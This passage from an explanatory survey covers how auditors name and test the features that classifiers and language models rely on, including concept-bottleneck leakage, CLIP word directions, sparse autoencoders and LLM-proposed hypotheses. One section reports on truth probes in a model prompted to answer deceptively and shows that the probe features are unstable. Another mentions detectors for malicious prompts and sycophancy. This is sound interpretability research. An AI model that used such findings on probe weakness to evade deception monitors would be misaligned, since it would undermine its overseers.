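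The size of the effect is less certain. In the three examples they give, the score starts at 0.51 or 0.52 and falls to between 0.45 and 0.49, so a small change is enough to cross the 0.5 threshold. Adding neutral words to the same comments would show how much of the effect comes from the word's meaning.

For ImageNet, crowd workers named the features. They saw three photographs from each of two categories that share a feature, described any common pattern, and judged whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Using two categories matters because photographs of snorkels, for example, share many things besides the one that activates the feature. Workers found a pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the original one. When the researchers edited water into photographs of other things, the sparse model classified them as snorkels, which supports the name "water".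 But asking whether a pattern belongs to the object or its surroundings can't identify a shortcut on the object itself, such as a surgeon's ink mark on the skin.

### Concept bottlenecks

A designer can also name the features before training. In a concept bottleneck model, people list concepts such as "has webbed feet" and label them in the training images. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes the model as two functions in sequence, $\hat c = g(x)$ and $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. The network $g$ predicts the concepts from the image, and $f$, usually a linear model or a decision tree, predicts the label from the concepts. $f$ should then be as easy to read as a named-cue baseline.

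The main danger is leakage, which occurs when a concept prediction carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. Suppose that the only concept in a model for chest X-rays is "fluid around the lung", and that in an invented dataset fluid is equally common with and without pneumonia. The network gives these probabilities of fluid:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 0.9 | 0.8 |
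| No fluid | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Every prediction is on the correct side of 0.5, so the network detects fluid perfectly. But a decision tree that splits these predictions at 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85 also gets every pneumonia label right, although knowing whether fluid is present doesn't help predict pneumonia. Someone reading the tree would think it diagnoses pneumonia from fluid. The extra information could come from anything in the film, including signs of which hospital it came from.

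*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the probabilities $\hat c$ add to the yes-or-no concepts $c$:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

If the two labels are equally common in the example, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty given $c$ alone and none given both $c$ and $\hat c$. So the leakage is 1 bit, the maximum for two balanced labels.

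*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates the problem using artificial datasets whose concepts hold no information about the label. A model that received the concept probabilities was still highly accurate, which only leakage can explain. In these datasets, rounding the probabilities to yes or no removed the leakage, and accuracy fell as it should. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that rounding may not always be enough. With a long list of concepts, for example, a network could get a few unimportant ones wrong in a pattern that reveals the label. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) adds that training both parts together has caused substantial leakage even when researchers removed the correlations between concepts.

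#### Measuring leakage

An auditor can test for leakage with concepts that should be irrelevant. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict "male". The paper's test orders the concepts from least to most correlated with the label and fits linear classifiers to the first one, the first two, and so on. If classifiers fitted to the predicted concepts do better than those fitted to the true ones, the predicted concepts contain extra information.

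*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by their leakage, which is how much more each predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, two more elaborate designs scored about 0.10, and ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM's low score is weak evidence in its favor, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. An auditor who compared only leakage would prefer ECBM, even though its concepts explain its predictions the least of the four.

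High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, as the X-ray example shows, or reveal how the network recognises a concept. A network could detect "webbed feet" from the water around a bird. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that researchers still have no systematic way to check this, since only the final layer is readable. Bottlenecks trained on random words are also far more accurate than chance, so a bottleneck's accuracy isn't evidence that its names are right.

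#### Checking a repair with the same concepts

In *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) used concepts to find a shortcut in an existing network. Their dataset, Waterbirds, shows land and water birds in front of land or water backgrounds. In the training images, the background usually matches the bird. The researchers trained predictors for named concepts on the network's features and fitted logical rules that reproduce its decisions. For a water bird that the network had misclassified as a land bird, a rule contained the concept "forest". They then retrained the network to remove the influence of the background, and the new rules contained no background concepts.

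This last check is weaker than it sounds. The method allows a concept in the rules only if the network's features predict it with at least 70% accuracy. After the repair, all the background concepts fell below this threshold, so the new rules couldn't have included them even if the background still had some influence. Accuracy on the worst-affected group of birds is better evidence. It was 94.4% after the repair, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training.

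### Words as directions

Models trained on pictures and their captions offer another source of names. CLIP, the best-known example, turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and it gives matching images and texts similar embeddings. Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, used this to describe a classifier in words. They fitted a logistic regression to image embeddings, then approximated its weight vector $w$ with the embeddings $t_j$ of chosen words:

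$$w \approx \sum_j \alpha_j\, t_j.$$

A large positive $\alpha_j$ means that the word points in the same direction as the label.

One of their tasks was to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless skin lesions. The classifier had an AUC of 0.831. The researchers selected 14 general words, such as "round" and "coarse", from properties and adjectives that ChatGPT supplied. "Low contrast" and "coarse" got the largest weights for melanoma, and "smooth" and "round" got the largest for harmless lesions. Most of these weights agree with medical knowledge, but "asymmetric" counted as evidence for a harmless lesion, although doctors regard asymmetry as a warning sign of melanoma.

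None of the 14 words could have revealed a shortcut such as ink on the skin. Doctors often mark suspicious lesions with a pen, so Agarwal and colleagues added the word "marker" themselves. Its weight was 0.11, about as large as the weights of the top words for melanoma. They also ranked the training images by how closely each matched "marker", after allowing for the other words. Among the top 10%, 45% were melanomas, compared with 32% of the rest. With about 147 images in the top group, this difference is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

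Some of the top images contained ruler markings instead of ink, so the name was too narrow. An auditor who relied on it and removed only pen marks would have left part of the shortcut in place. For breast scans, the researchers added "clip", after the metal clips that doctors leave at biopsy sites. Its weight was 0.06, and the cancer rates were 57% and 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

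The words also describe very little of either classifier. The cosine similarity between the true weight vector and its approximation was 0.10 for melanoma and 0.11 for breast masses. Squaring these values shows that the words account for about 1% of the vector's squared length. By this measure, they fit the classifiers no better than they would fit a random direction. On average, 14 words would account for 2.7% (14/512) of a random direction in a 512-number embedding and 1.8% in a 768-number one, the two usual sizes for this type of CLIP model.

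Agarwal and colleagues also tested the words by giving them to 12 people without medical training. The participants' accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0% on skin lesions but stayed close to chance on breast masses. The melanoma result suggests that the top words carry useful information. Everyone saw the same images twice, so a control group given random words would have made the evidence stronger.

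#### Taking the list from captions

A longer list makes it less likely that a cue is missing. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) used one program to caption the training images and another to extract phrases from the captions. They used a language model and a dictionary database to remove phrases that describe the categories themselves. They then scored each remaining phrase by how much better it matches the weights of one category than those of the category it matches least.

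For the ImageNet category "fire truck", this method picked out "firemen". To test that feature, the researchers generated 1,000 images of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second, where it predicted "fire truck" 93.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the classifier relies on firemen if the pictures contain no fire trucks. An auditor should check for trucks by eye, because an image generator has also learned associations and may add one when the prompt mentions firemen.

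The list still depends on what the captions mention. A captioning program may describe firemen but omit a faint scanner mark, and the method can't score a phrase that never appears in the captions.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take the opposite approach by finding the features first and leaving the names until later. As *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, they approximate a list of activations $x$ as a sum of learned directions $d_j$:

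$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j,$$

where most of the amounts $z_j$ are zero for any given input. The hope is that each direction corresponds to one concept, whereas a single activation in the original network often responds to several unrelated ones. An auditor can then fit a linear classifier to the $z_j$ and read its weights.

A language model usually names the features. It receives texts that activate a feature to different degrees and writes a short description. If the texts are all news reports about fires, the description may be "fires" even though the feature responds to news agency style.

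The evidence is mixed on whether such features make good classifiers. Fomin cites a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 tasks, in which classifiers using SAE features did worse than classifiers using the original activations in 98% of settings. Fomin found the same pattern when detecting malicious prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, where the AUC on held-out datasets was 0.838 for SAE features and 0.912 for the original activations. With Gemma-3-27B, SAE features did better, averaging 76.2% accuracy compared with 68.3% for the original activations.

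SAE features can also preserve a shortcut well. A classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using Llama's SAE features, compared with 86.4% using the original activations of the same layer. This helps explain why many of the features with the largest weights failed Fomin's coefficient retention test. Fomin also multiplied each feature's contribution by its retention, which changed the list of the 20 most important features for 98% of prompts. Nobody has yet checked whether people find the new lists more accurate.

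*Position* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results, arguing that SAEs are best suited to discovering unknown concepts and that other methods are often better for acting on known ones. An auditor may accept a somewhat less accurate classifier if it reveals a cue that nobody had thought to list.

SAEs can still help remove a known shortcut. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, studied skin images in which coloured bandages appear in half of the harmless cases but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. People marked which images had a bandage, and the researchers set the 1% of SAE features most correlated with those marks to zero. With 100 marked images, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages from 33.5% to 74.9% without retraining the network.

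The results were weaker for AlexNet on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 20.2% to 41.2%, while two competing methods using the same number of labels reached 53.1% and 58.4%. ResNet-50's accuracy on Waterbirds stayed roughly constant until the researchers had switched off more than 70% of the features. They interpret this as robustness, but it also means that the method's success doesn't identify which features encode the background. Switching off random features would be a useful comparison.

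### A truth probe with no fixed list of features

An auditor has to identify the features a classifier relies on before naming them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that which features these are can depend on an arbitrary setting. They studied the language model Gemma-2-9B when it was given factual statements and told to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Earlier researchers had trained an unpenalized logistic regression as a probe for truth in the model's activations. Tiwari and colleagues refitted this probe with increasingly strong penalties.

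The probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. The researchers compared the lists of the 30 features with the largest weights using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last column shows the index converted back into counts.

| Penalty | Jaccard index with the unpenalised probe | Shared features out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
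| Weak | 0.62 | 23 |
| Medium | 0.43 | 18 |
| Strong | 0.07 | 4 |

With the strongest penalty, 26 of the 30 features on the original list were gone, but the probe classified its training statements almost as well. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that "the features the probe relies on" is not well defined unless someone arbitrarily fixes the penalty. Each fitted probe has definite weights, but many different probes fit the data. The two rain sensors in Manning's tutorial have the same problem on a small scale, because the readings determine only the sum of their weights. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so they allow far more alternative sets of weights.

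Cross-validation would pick one penalty, but a small difference in held-out accuracy is a poor reason to trust one list of features over another. An auditor should report the features that stay near the top across a range of penalties and should not name the others as the basis of the decision. Tiwari and colleagues avoided the problem by using a different truth probe that has no penalty to set.

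An SAE feature contributes $z_j\,(w \cdot d_j)$ to a fixed probe's score, so a feature whose direction closely matches the probe contributes nothing when it is inactive. Removing the 16 best-matching features changed 6.1% of the model's answers, compared with 17.6% for 16 features chosen for both match and activity, and 0.8% for 16 random features.

Removing features can also show that a name for them is wrong. The result of removing another set of 16 features fits the name "evidence for answering True" better than "deception", even though these features matched the probe and strongly affected the model's answer. Removing them changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, whereas removing a tendency to deceive should have raised it.

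### Letting a language model propose the cue

A name given after the fact is a hypothesis about what activates a feature. A language model can produce such hypotheses in large numbers, and a regression can then test them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a procedure by Movva and colleagues that starts with an SAE:

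1. The SAE turns each text into a list of feature activations.
2. A regression with an L1 penalty selects the features that best predict the label.
3. A language model compares texts that strongly activate a selected feature with texts that don't activate it, and describes the difference.

The 2026 paper changes the second step so that the auditor can control for known variables. If longer answers tend to win votes, for example, the auditor can include length in the regression and select only features that predict the winner among answers of similar length.

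*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends following this kind of search with a separate test of the hypotheses. The test should use new texts, as after any screening of many cues, and the description in place of the original feature. A person or a second language model marks which new texts match the description, and the auditor fits a regression to these marks.

An invented example shows why the replacement matters. Half of 1,000 prompts are malicious. An SAE feature is active in 100 of them, of which 80 are malicious, and a language model describes it as "asks for a password". Someone then marks the 100 prompts that fit this description, but the feature is active in only 40 of those. If the 40 are typical of prompts where the feature is active, and the other 60 are typical of prompts where it isn't, about 32 + 28 = 60 of the marked prompts are malicious. The odds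 of a malicious prompt are 4 to 1 when the feature is active but only 1.5 to 1 when the description fits. The feature does help predict which prompts are malicious, but most of its weight comes from something the description doesn't mention.

Ravuru and Srivastava's short programs avoid this gap because each program both defines and measures its cue. A program's informal title can still mislead, so an auditor should read the code. The features in the sycophancy study lie in between, because a language model had to judge which responses showed them.

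### Catching wrong names and missing cues

An easier way to test a description is to ask a language model to predict, from the description alone, where the feature will be active in new text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the correlation between the predicted and true activations measures how faithful the description is. This test catches descriptions that are too broad or too narrow, but it can miss an error when two cues nearly always occur together. For example, if firemen nearly always appear with fire trucks, the descriptions "firemen" and "fire truck" would predict almost the same activations.

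To separate such cues, the auditor has to find or create inputs that contain one but not the other. Editing the input should change both the feature's activation and the prediction. If adding firemen changes the prediction but leaves the supposed "firemen" feature inactive, the classifier responds to firemen through some other feature and the name is wrong.

Tests in which people judge names also need a control, since people can see a pattern in almost anything. Wong and colleagues examined misclassified photographs that the model would have classified correctly without one feature. They showed workers the generated picture for that feature and asked whether it matched the photograph. The workers saw a match for 70.7% of the photographs, compared with 16.6% when the researchers substituted a random feature. The difference supports the explanation, because workers who agree too readily could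 produce a high first figure on their own.

None of these tests can find a cue that is missing from the list. A large gap in accuracy between the named features and the full model suggests that a cue is missing, but a small gap proves little, because the named features can carry the same information as the missing cue. In the melanoma study, the 14 original words included several that matched medical knowledge, and nothing in their weights indicated ink.

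An auditor can plant a cue and see whether the method finds it. *SpurAudio* (2026) provides suitable audio recordings, in which the background noise is correlated with the category in one test set but not in another. Two networks were less accurate when this correlation was broken, by about 10 points at their final layer and by a smaller amount after the first layer. An auditor could apply a naming method to such a network and check whether "background noise" appears on the list. If it doesn't, the method would probably miss similar cues in real recordings. Even if it does, the method might still miss a quieter cue, such as the hum of a particular microphone.
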